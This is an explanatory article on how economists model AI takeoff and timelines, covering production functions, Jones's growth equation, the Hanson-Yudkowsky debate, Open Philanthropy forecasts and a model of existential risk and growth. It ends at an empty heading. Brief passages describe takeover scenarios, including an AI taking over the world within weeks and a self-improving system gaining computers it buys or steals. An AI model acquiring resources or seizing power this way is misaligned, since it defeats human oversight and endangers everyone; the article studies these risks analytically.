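# Economists in AI Safety: Forecasting, Takeoff Models and Governance

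## What are the takeoff and timeline debates, and which economic ideas do they use?

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of this work relies on forecasts of how quickly AI will advance, which for a long time came mostly from computer scientists and philosophers. Since about 2023, trained economists have joined them, working at organisations that test AI systems, forecasting groups, policy institutes and AI companies. They study how fast AI will improve and how that will affect economies and societies.

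Forecasters ask when AI will match people at most cognitive work and how fast it will advance afterwards. Forecasts of when AI will reach this or some other stated level of capability are called timelines. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and people disagree over whether that would take months or decades. A forecaster can combine almost any timeline with any speed of takeoff, such as human-level AI in 2050 with a takeoff of a few weeks, or human-level AI in 2028 followed by a generation of slow improvement. Many economists instead define the milestone by its effects and ask about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

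### Why speed matters for safety

Faster AI progress leaves less time for testing, regulation and repair. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider a tenfold increase in the pace of AI progress, which would compress a year of advances into about five weeks. A three-month safety evaluation would then span two and a half years of progress at today's pace, and its results would describe a system that had long since been replaced.

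Defences also do not all speed up at the same rate. For example, Chan and colleagues note that AI could accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture vaccines and give them to one recipient at a time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that bigger jumps between models would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems, and that a developer a few months ahead of its rivals would have a much larger lead in capability. On the other hand, AI might become superhuman in mathematics or computer security long before it is superhuman in general, which would give institutions more warning. AI systems could also speed up safety research.

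Much of the worry about a fast takeoff comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965. The term has no settled meaning, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. In a note published by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, the economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham found that some writers apply the term to any feedback from AI to its own improvement, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or for AI that improves itself with no human help. Ord uses it in the broadest sense, including cases where people still do nearly all the work. Writers also define "intelligence explosion" differently. Chan and colleagues use it to mean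 years of progress compressed into months or less, whereas *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

The takeoff debate is about substance as well as vocabulary. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) contrasts the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that self-improvement could lead to an intelligence explosion, with critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet, who expects diminishing returns to prevent one. Economists have spent decades measuring diminishing returns in other industries, and they have applied the same methods to AI.

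### Production functions and elasticities

A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. A common textbook form for a whole economy is

Y = A · K^0.3 · L^0.7

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour and A is the level of technology. Let K and L both equal 100 and A equal 1. Output is then 100. Doubling capital alone raises it to about 123, and doubling capital and labour together raises it to 200.

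The exponents are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed, so in this economy one percent more capital yields about 0.3 percent more output. Economists can often estimate elasticities from spending. Cunningham and colleagues show that when doubling all inputs doubles output, a firm that minimizes its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's elasticity. If a firm spends 30 percent of its budget on computers, this implies that it believes their elasticity is about 0.3.

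How easily can one input stand in for another? The elasticity of substitution measures this. Formally, it is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. Take a laboratory that produces research from researchers and computing power, weighted equally, with one unit of each yielding one unit of research. Now give it a hundred times the computing power and no more researchers. The standard formula for this case is

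research = (½ · compute^ρ + ½ · researchers^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1−ρ). The outcome depends heavily on that number:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output after compute rises 100-fold |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 30 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | about 2 |

In the last row, extra computing power could never raise output above 2, because the number of researchers is fixed. When the elasticity is below one, the scarcer input limits output. Which input is scarce can change, as Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, described in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a late-2024 research summary for the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Before industrialisation, land was the bottleneck and labour was cheap. Afterwards machines multiplied, labour became the bottleneck, and living standards in advanced economies rose about twentyfold.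 If AI could do all human work, labour would no longer be the bottleneck.

Growth accounting uses the production function to divide observed growth among its sources. Suppose output grew by 3 percent in a year, capital by 4 percent and labour by 1 percent. With the elasticities above, capital accounts for 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points of the growth and labour for 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The remaining 1.1 points are attributed to technology. Economists call this remainder growth in total factor productivity, which a Cato Institute volume on the growth slowdown defines as growth in output per unit of labour and capital. Because the method infers technology from what the measured inputs don't explain, the remainder also includes any error in measuring those inputs. If workers became better educated but the statistician counted only the number of workers, the gain would be attributed to technology.

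### Ideas that get harder to find

Growth accounting measures technology without explaining where it comes from. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a theory in which research produces it but new ideas become harder to find, the theory now known as semi-endogenous growth. Its central equation is

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the amount of new technology added per unit of time. L is the number of researchers and A is the existing technology. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most one and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's efforts when they work at the same time, which economists call stepping on toes. With λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers increases new technology by only 41 percent. The exponent β (beta) accounts for fishing out, which means that researchers find the easiest ideas first. Some versions add a constant for the productivity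 of each researcher, which changes only the units.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, L^λ / A^β. As A rises, this rate falls unless L rises enough to compensate. The rate stays constant only when it equals λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce. With λ = 1 and β = 2, the number of researchers must grow by 4 percent a year to keep technology growing at 2 percent, and if that number stops rising, growth gradually fades. Ord explains that for Jones, the additional researchers came from a growing population, which better technology had made possible. A workforce made of software could grow far faster than any population, which is why the equation has become central to arguments about takeoff.

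The best-known evidence that β is above zero comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They defined research productivity as growth per researcher and tracked it over decades. They used a concrete measure of output in each field, such as the density of transistors on a chip or the harvest per acre. To estimate the effective number of researchers, they mostly divided research spending by the wage of highly educated workers.

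Research productivity fell nearly everywhere. Doubling chip density on the schedule known as Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to a Chicago Booth summary of the study, the effective number of researchers rose almost 24-fold for corn and soybeans and six- to tenfold for cotton and wheat. Across some 15,000 US companies, research productivity fell by about 9 percent a year.

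Much depends on the wage used to convert dollars into researchers. As more people attend college, the average graduate may become less able, and graduate earnings would then understate how fast the price of a given quality of researcher has risen. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, therefore repeated the calculation with a wage that grows one percentage point faster each year. That choice reduces the measured decline, and most of the decline survives it:

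| Field | Period | Change in research productivity, per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 |
| Chip density (Moore's law) | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 |
| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 1.6 |
| Corn yields, two measures | 1969–2009 | −8.9% and −5.2% | 6.4 and 3.8 |
| Cotton yields, two measures | 1969–2009 | −2.4% and +2.3% | 1.8 and −1.7 |
| Sales of US companies | three decades | −10.1% | 1.0 |

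The last two columns can lead to different conclusions. β is the rate at which research productivity declines divided by the rate at which the technology improves. Chip density doubled about every two years, or roughly 35 percent a year, so a decline of 5.8 percent gives a β of only about 0.2. Chip research lost productivity faster than research in the economy as a whole, but each step forward made the next one only slightly harder. The second fact matters more for forecasting AI because the equation uses β. A field can employ 18 times as many researchers as before and still have a small β if its technology has improved enormously over the same period.

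An essay in an OECD volume disputes this interpretation with a simplified example. In it, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. That is growth of 1.5 percent on a base of 100 bushels, but only 1 percent on a base of 150. Bloom and colleagues would treat the falling percentage as evidence that ideas had become harder to find, while a critic can point out that the same effort kept producing the same number of extra bushels. In Jones's equation, this is the case β = 1. The objection has some force as a point about wording, but less against the corn estimates, which put β well above 1. At those values, constant effort would add fewer bushels every year. The two accounts also start from different facts, because Bloom and colleagues counted research aimed at particular crops and found it rising steeply.

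### The same tools applied to AI

Cunningham and colleagues describe AI progress with two linked production functions. In the first, training compute (the computing power used to train a model) and algorithmic efficiency produce capabilities. In the second, researchers use experimental compute (the computing power used to test research ideas) and growing help from AI systems to improve algorithmic efficiency. This help creates a feedback loop, and the elasticities in the loop determine whether it is strong enough for progress to keep speeding up by itself.

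Algorithmic efficiency takes the place of A. It is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that halves the compute required doubles the efficiency. By one simple measure in the paper, the compute needed to train a model to match the language model GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Like technology in growth accounting, algorithmic efficiency is a remainder that includes every gain not explained by additional computing power, so gains from better training data can be counted in it unnoticed.

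All the inputs have grown much faster than those of ordinary industries. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, the total staff of leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. By one estimate, experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10 percent. In late 2024, Korinek put annual growth at fourfold for training compute and 2.5-fold for efficiency. These multiply, so "effective compute" grows tenfold a year. The efficiency figure is less certain than the compute figure. Recent estimates range from about threefold a year for the main phase of training to tenfold for the whole process, which over three years would compound to about 27-fold and 1,000-fold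 respectively.

Output is even harder to measure, because capability has no natural unit. Single benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, cover narrow skills, and models soon reach the top scores. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which uses a technique from educational testing to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. This allows two models to be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the scale is anchored at 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates in which ten times the training compute adds about 15 points. But a point has no fixed economic meaning, and any elasticity that involves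 capability depends on the scale chosen.

METR's time horizon uses a more intuitive unit, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half the tasks that take such a person two hours. The model is still some way from being able to replace that person, who would be expected to succeed much more often and on work that nobody had set up as a test. Cunningham and colleagues call both measures flawed, and they separate the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that raise economic output. A score can rise through gains in the narrow capabilities alone.

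These tools turn the dispute over takeoff into a set of quantities to estimate. Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could slow an intelligence explosion. Diminishing returns correspond to β, and to λ where researchers duplicate one another's work. The effects of limited compute or data, and of tasks that are hard to automate, depend on the elasticity of substitution. The fourth friction is time, since a training run can last three months or more, and Jones's equation has no term for it. This omission is Ord's main criticism of the economics-inspired models.

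Ord's paper uses economic models, but he is a philosopher, which shows why the use of such models is a poor guide to who is an economist. Here, "economist" means someone with graduate training or professional research experience in economics. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* has nine authors who all meet this definition, and Korinek does too. Many people who write production functions for AI do not, and some computer scientists were modelling an intelligence explosion with similar equations as early as 1985.

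## Who argued about takeoff before economists arrived in numbers?

Mathematicians and computer scientists began the argument about takeoff, and for decades they were most of its participants. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) cite Alan Turing, Marvin Minsky and Ray Solomonoff among the earlier writers on the intelligence explosion. But an economist took one side of the best-known debate on the subject, and models borrowed from economics shaped the forecasts of the following decade, though most of the people who built those models had not trained as economists.

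In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a British mathematician and statistician who had worked with Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is the widely quoted version of the argument, but Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, dates Good's first account of it to 1959.

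Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that diminishing returns or a shortage of some other input could prevent it. Suppose a machine does research 10 percent faster than its human designers, but the next 10 percent gain takes twice as much work as the first. The machine then needs about 1.8 times as long to make the second gain as people needed to make the first, and the process slows down. Good gave no way to tell whether the process would speed up or slow down.

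### Hanson's argument from past growth

Robin Hanson is a professor of economics at George Mason University. He also trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher. In 1998 he wrote down equations for an economy in which computers can do skilled human work, and concluded that such an economy would double in size in a matter of months. He gave a less technical version in *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. There he divided history into eras of roughly steady growth, using population to stand in for output in the earliest one:

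| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold |

Hanson wrote that if another transition brought a similar speed-up, the world economy would soon take between a week and a month to double. His own figures imply a longer doubling time, between about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) and about three months (15 years divided by 60). Either would still be far outside historical experience.

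The pattern rests on two transitions, plus two earlier ones that Hanson called very speculative. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he put the chance that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. He also said on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the magazine's opening was bolder than the draft he had sent in.

Hanson reasoned that an invention confined to one sector could not cause such a jump, because each sector is a small part of the economy. Replacing human labour could, since wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. He expected the replacement to come from whole brain emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain in detail and run a working model of it on a computer. Growth would then speed up for three reasons, even if the emulations were no smarter than people. Factories can produce computers faster than families can raise and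 educate workers. The cost of computing falls much faster than the economy grows, and the cost of a worker would fall at the same rate as computing. A larger market for computers would also bring more research into improving them.

### One machine or many firms

In a series of blog posts in late 2008, Hanson debated takeoff with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was self-taught and worked at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Both men thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed most about how likely a single hand-coded AI was to go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

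Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve one another, keeps the improvements secret, and emerges only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work, then described a real case that came close. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

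Hanson then listed influences on how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. The lead is larger when a few design choices determine quality, or when earlier wins help the leader win again. It is smaller when firms buy inputs from one another, share standards, or can learn what their rivals are doing. Hanson called this last influence "info leaks". He thought it was the main reason farming and industry had spread among many groups, whereas the earliest form of life eliminated every alternative. If ideas continued to leak, many firms would share in the gains from AI.

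Yudkowsky argued that earlier improvements accumulated while the process producing them stayed almost fixed. Evolution produced ever more complex animals, but the animals hardly changed how evolution works. People produced science and industry with brains that have the same basic structure as those of the first farmers. An AI that understood its own source code could improve the process itself, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next. Haggstrom (2013) summarised the scenario as an AI becoming able to take over the world within perhaps weeks or even hours.

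On this view, Hanson's growth eras are poor evidence because people with unmodified brains produced the last few of them. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to Moore's law. Human engineers set its pace, so nobody should expect it to hold if minds that think a million times faster take over. Hanson replied that the theory was new and untested, and that its implications for history fit the evidence badly. He argued that it implied human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, yet the three increases look similar in size. He added that it also seemed to imply that writing caused the rise of farming, although few early farmers could write and their writing did little to improve their crops.

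Hanson had stronger evidence, since he could point to cases and Yudkowsky mostly could not. But those cases do not settle the dispute, because neither Engelbart's tools nor any other invention on Hanson's list changed the brains of the people who used them. If a system can redesign its own thinking, there is no earlier case to compare it with, so confidence in either answer is hard to justify.

Both men also misjudged how AI would develop. Hanson expected brain emulation to come first and Yudkowsky expected hand-written code, but today's leading systems learn from enormous amounts of data. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that such systems advanced faster and earlier than the view he had defended against Hanson implied. Few economists took much notice at the time. One writer on Econlib, an economics website, sided conditionally with Hanson on a gradual, decentralised takeoff, but was surprised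 that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all.

### Yudkowsky borrows from economics

Before the debate, at a conference in Oxford, Hanson had suggested that Yudkowsky use production functions and check his theory against past growth rates. Yudkowsky recalled that this had never occurred to him: "It seemed like something only an economist would try to do." Five years later, he took up part of the suggestion. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) restated the dispute as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself.

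He illustrated the answer with a nuclear reactor. Let k be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to. Below one, the reaction dies out. In the first human-made chain reaction, in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky matched three positions on AI to three ranges of k:

- With k below one, self-improvement fizzles. Suppose that the return on an amount of work is its logarithm. An AI that invests 1,000 units gets back 6.908, and if it reinvests that as well, the return rises only to 6.915.
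- With k slightly above one, AI speeds up economic growth gradually, and the whole economy contributes more to AI research than any single system does. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- With k far above one, a single system improves itself rapidly through better software and extra computers that it buys or steals, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

The comparison with uranium fails in one respect, which is why Yudkowsky turned to economics. An AI that runs short of one resource can put its effort into another, whereas uranium can't work around a control rod. Firms make similar substitutions when the price of an input rises, and microeconomists study those choices.

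Yudkowsky's evidence was mixed. Each doubling of computing power gives a fixed chess program about the same gain in playing strength, which suggests steeply diminishing returns. But chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than the hardware. Human evolution also offered some support for a rapid takeoff, because successive advances had not taken longer and longer. He proposed that researchers write each position as a set of growth curves, state which historical facts would rule a curve out, combine the positions in a common model and then assign probabilities. He completed none of these steps. He expected even a finished model to answer only a few yes-or-no questions, and he was already confident that the answer to the main one was yes.

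Yudkowsky cited a 2010 survey by the futurist Anders Sandberg that found a notable lack of models of an intelligence explosion. Ord notes, however, that Solomonoff, in 1985, and the roboticist Hans Moravec, from 1999, had modelled AI labour speeding up Moore's law. Like many later economic models, theirs treated better computers as additional researchers. Yudkowsky wanted a model of minds that design smarter minds, which is different from adding more researchers. Ord thinks such a model is still missing.

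### Tests and definitions based on growth

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won the Nobel prize, published *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* as a working paper in 2015 and in an economics journal in 2021. In his model, if the elasticity of substitution between computing and other inputs is above one and computing keeps getting cheaper, capital should take a growing share of national income, while productivity and wages should grow faster and faster. Nordhaus looked for these signs in national statistics and found that capital's share had risen slowly, but most of the other signs were missing. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

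That was a fair reading of the economy before modern language models. But economy-wide statistics would show an acceleration only once AI was doing a noticeable share of the world's work, so they would miss one that was still confined to a few laboratories.

In 2018 Paul Christiano, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, defined slow and fast takeoff in terms of economic growth. His essay *Takeoff speeds* calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A takeoff would be slow if output doubled between 2030 and 2034 and again during 2035, but fast if output grew by 5 percent a year until 2035 and then doubled in 2036. Even a slow takeoff requires growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent today.

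Christiano expected a slow takeoff because people would already be profiting from somewhat weaker AI systems before extremely powerful ones arrived. Supporters of a fast takeoff often replied that human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans built a civilisation. He answered that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to build civilisations, so that ability could appear abruptly, whereas AI developers try to make their systems useful from the start. World output has not come close to doubling in four years, so nobody can yet use his definition to tell which side was right.

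### Forecasts from Open Philanthropy

Three forecasts from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the early work on AI risk, took economic methods further. The first, David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), followed the economist Michael Kremer. Ord recounts that Kremer found in 1993 that growth over the last million years was roughly proportional to population. Growth of this kind accelerates. If an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size and the first doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, then 25, and output becomes infinite after 200 years.

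Roodman added random shocks to his model and fitted it to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In the fitted model, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047. He did not expect this to happen, and took the result as a sign that steady growth may not last. The model already did not fit the slow growth of recent decades well, and world growth has not picked up since. Roodman's degree is in mathematics, but he had spent years doing statistical research on economic development, so he counts as an economist here.

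Ajeya Cotra, who had studied electrical engineering and computer science, circulated *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* in 2020. She used biological comparisons to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. Her lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, and her highest was all the computation nervous systems performed over evolution. She then projected chip prices, budgets and algorithmic progress to estimate when someone could afford the training run.

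Cotra's median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved her estimate to about 2040. The original forecast now looks slow partly because she assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing power needed every two to three years, an efficiency gain of about 25 to 40 percent a year. Recent estimates put the gain at threefold or more a year.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson, who had studied physics and philosophy, turned from the date of transformative AI to the speed of takeoff. His report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. The model works as follows:

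1. The level of effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can perform. Davidson's best guess was that going from 20 to 100 percent would take 10,000 times as much.
2. Companies and governments spend more on chips, training runs and research as AI becomes more valuable.
3. That research improves both hardware and algorithms, but with diminishing returns, as in Jones's theory.
4. AI takes over a growing share of the research tasks. Tasks that only people can do still limit the pace.
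5. Better hardware and algorithms raise effective compute, which lets AI perform more tasks, and the cycle starts again.

Davidson ran this simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median takeoff lasted about three years.

If effective compute grew tenfold a year, roughly its pace in late 2024, a 10,000-fold increase would take four years with no further acceleration. The three-year estimate requires growth of about 21-fold a year. At a steady tenfold pace, a million-fold gap would take six years to close and a hundredfold gap would take two. The estimate therefore depends at least as much on the size of the gap as on the feedback from AI research.

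The gap was a judgment informed by loose comparisons, because nobody had measured how the share of tasks that AI can automate rises with effective compute. The forecast is also hard to score, because there is still no agreed measure of when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive work. Even people who accept the model can disagree over whether the takeoff Davidson forecast has begun.

Cunningham and colleagues credit the report as an early formal model of AI takeoff. But it lacked estimates of several important quantities from inside AI companies, such as how much an additional researcher or chip adds to algorithmic progress. A simulation also shows only what happens for a given set of numbers, not the general condition under which progress would keep accelerating. In 2017, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had derived such conditions for the automation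 of the whole economy, and Davidson and his co-authors did so for AI research in papers from 2025 and 2026.

Little of this work went through academic review, either. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog, Christiano posted his essay online, and Yudkowsky, Roodman, Cotra and Davidson published reports through their employers. Of the takeoff work from 2008 to 2023 described above, only Nordhaus's paper was peer reviewed by an economics journal, and he was also the most sceptical that a singularity was near.

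## How did effective altruism bring economists to AI?

Open Philanthropy published the forecasts by Roodman, Cotra and Davidson. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many effective altruists are longtermists, who think that people's actions today matter most for their effects on the far future.

That view raised questions that economists had studied for decades, including how much the future should count. The pure discount rate is the rate at which a benefit loses value merely because it comes later. At 2 percent a year, a life saved a thousand years from now counts for about one 400-millionth as much as a life saved today. At a rate of zero, the two count equally, and the far future can outweigh everything else. Longtermists also wanted to know whether economic growth makes civilisation safer, and how much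 a society should give up to prevent a catastrophe that may never happen. AI was one of several possible catastrophes, alongside nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so an economist could come to AI from work on discounting, population or growth.

### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened at the University of Oxford in 2018 to do global priorities research, the academic study of how to do the most good. It employed philosophers, economists and psychologists, and tried to interest other academics in questions universities had neglected. The philosopher Hilary Greaves was its founding director. Eva Vivalt, an economist, later took leave from the University of Toronto to run it, as she explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*.

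Most of GPI's economics had little to do with AI. Its economists wrote about discounting, falling birth rates, the funding of charities and how far the results of one policy trial apply elsewhere. Its final publication list has only five economics papers under AI. Topics covered by staff members included using stock prices to measure AI-driven risk and delegating tasks to an AI with imperfect recall. Research affiliates contributed the two papers on growth. One, by Charles Jones, is about how much existential risk is worth accepting for faster growth, and the other is a review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek.

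Trammell was a doctoral student in economics at Oxford. At GPI he also studied when philanthropists should spend their money and how people with different degrees of patience pay for public goods. He then moved to Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, where he studies what full automation would do to research and growth.

His review with Korinek, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, first appeared as a GPI working paper in 2020, and the NBER issued a new version in 2023. It sorts existing models by how AI might end two long-standing regularities of rich economies, steady growth in output per person and a stable share of income for workers. By the time GPI closed, the review was forthcoming in the Annual Review of Economics. That journal surveys established fields, which suggests that economists outside the movement had begun to treat the subject as an established field.

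GPI closed at the end of July 2025. It gave no reason on its website, but expected other researchers to continue its work.

### A model of growth and survival

The community's main theoretical paper began as a summer project. In 2019 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, was a research fellow under Trammell's supervision at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied existential risk. Aschenbrenner posted a first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, and GPI issued a revised version, *Existential risk and growth* (2020), as a working paper. Trammell later joined as co-author, and the two rebuilt the model. By then Aschenbrenner worked at Situational Awareness, an investment firm.

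Economists had modelled catastrophes before, but often as events that destroy a fixed fraction of consumption. In those models, a society doesn't spend a larger share of its income on protection as it grows richer. Extinction is different because it also destroys the future, and a richer society has a better future to lose.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a society that has no safety policy. Each level of technology carries some annual risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. Suppose the society must pass through a stage with a risk of 0.1 percent a year. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 5 percent. If the society moves through it twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the total risk is about 2.5 percent.

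Faster growth helps only if later stages become safer. If they don't, a catastrophe will happen sooner or later at any speed, so faster growth can't make it more likely. Stopping growth doesn't help either, because even a small annual risk makes catastrophe certain eventually if it never falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. Annual risk might be lower than it is today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

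Why would later stages be safer? The second part of the paper gives an economic reason. Annual risk, written δ, now depends on policy as well as technology:

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that society could consume, and δ̄ is a constant. Policy sets x, the share of potential consumption that people enjoy. They sacrifice the rest for safety, for instance by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the risk, while halving x cuts the risk by three-quarters. A society that doubles its technology and keeps its consumption unchanged has halved x, so its risk falls by half.

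A third number, γ (gamma), measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With γ = 1.5, each doubling of consumption cuts the value of one more unit by about 65 percent. A poor society accepts risky technologies because it badly needs what they produce, while a rich one pays for safety because it gains less from extra consumption and has more to lose. Annual risk rises and then falls, a pattern the paper calls an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that some economists have proposed for pollution. The peak would be a "time of perils" that civilisation passes through only once.

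Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulated this with the values of α, β and γ above, growth and discount rates of 2 percent a year, and a present risk of existential catastrophe of about 0.1 percent a year. In the simulation, annual risk rises for roughly another 25 years and then falls, and civilisation has about a 65 percent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. In the very long run, potential consumption keeps growing by 2 percent a year, but actual consumption grows by only 0.8 percent because the rest of the gain goes to safety. Annual risk then falls by 0.4 percent a year.

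Now suppose that technology jumps ten years ahead overnight. Annual risk rises from about 0.10 to 0.12 percent, but society avoids the risk it would have faced in those ten years, so its chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points. Faster growth thus raises risk now but lowers it overall, although the benefit is small for a decade of progress.

### When the result fails

The conclusion depends on several assumptions, some of which would reverse it:

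| Assumption | Effect of faster growth on total risk |
|---|---|
| The simulation's assumptions hold | Lowers it |
| Extra consumption keeps more of its value (γ of 1 or less) | None, because catastrophe is certain, though it may come sooner |
| Safety spending can't keep up with technology (β no greater than α) | None, because only giving up all consumption would prevent catastrophe |
| Safety improves on its own schedule, whatever the speed of technology | Can raise it, even to certainty |
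| Danger comes from developing technologies, with no safety policy | Lowers it, raises it or leaves it unchanged |

Estimates of γ above 1 are common in macroeconomics, so the second row is not the most worrying. The fourth row is more relevant to AI. In the paper's example, technology raises risk, while safety measures that don't depend on technology reduce it in proportion to the square of elapsed time. Civilisation has about a 14 percent chance of surviving forever if technology grows with the square root of time, but no chance if it grows with time to the power of 1.5. Safety research that needs years of human work could follow such a fixed schedule while AI capabilities advance much faster.

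The last row concerns what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. Nick Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn, any of which might destroy civilisation. Drawing them faster brings the danger forward without changing the total risk. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's draft compared this to crossing a yard in the rain. Running normally keeps a person drier, but if the raindrops hung motionless in the air, a runner would hit as many as a walker.

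In the model, the effect of faster development on total risk depends on how steeply annual risk rises with speed. If doubling the speed doubles annual risk, total risk stays the same. It rises if annual risk more than doubles and falls if annual risk increases by less. Good policy makes it much easier for faster development to lower total risk, because people respond to higher risk by spending more on safety. With the simulation's values, a brief acceleration would lower total risk unless doubling the speed multiplied annual risk by more than 32. But this threshold applies only once society has begun to make sacrifices for safety, which in the simulation is still about 25 years away. It also assumes that one safety measure can guard against many experiments. Testing wastewater for new diseases does this, whereas protective equipment must be bought again for every laboratory.

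In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner looked for the growth rate that minimises total risk and found that it is typically above zero and may be high. This is more cautious than Aschenbrenner's early slogan that stagnation is risky and growth leads to safety, because it allows that growth can be too fast.

### Objections and replies

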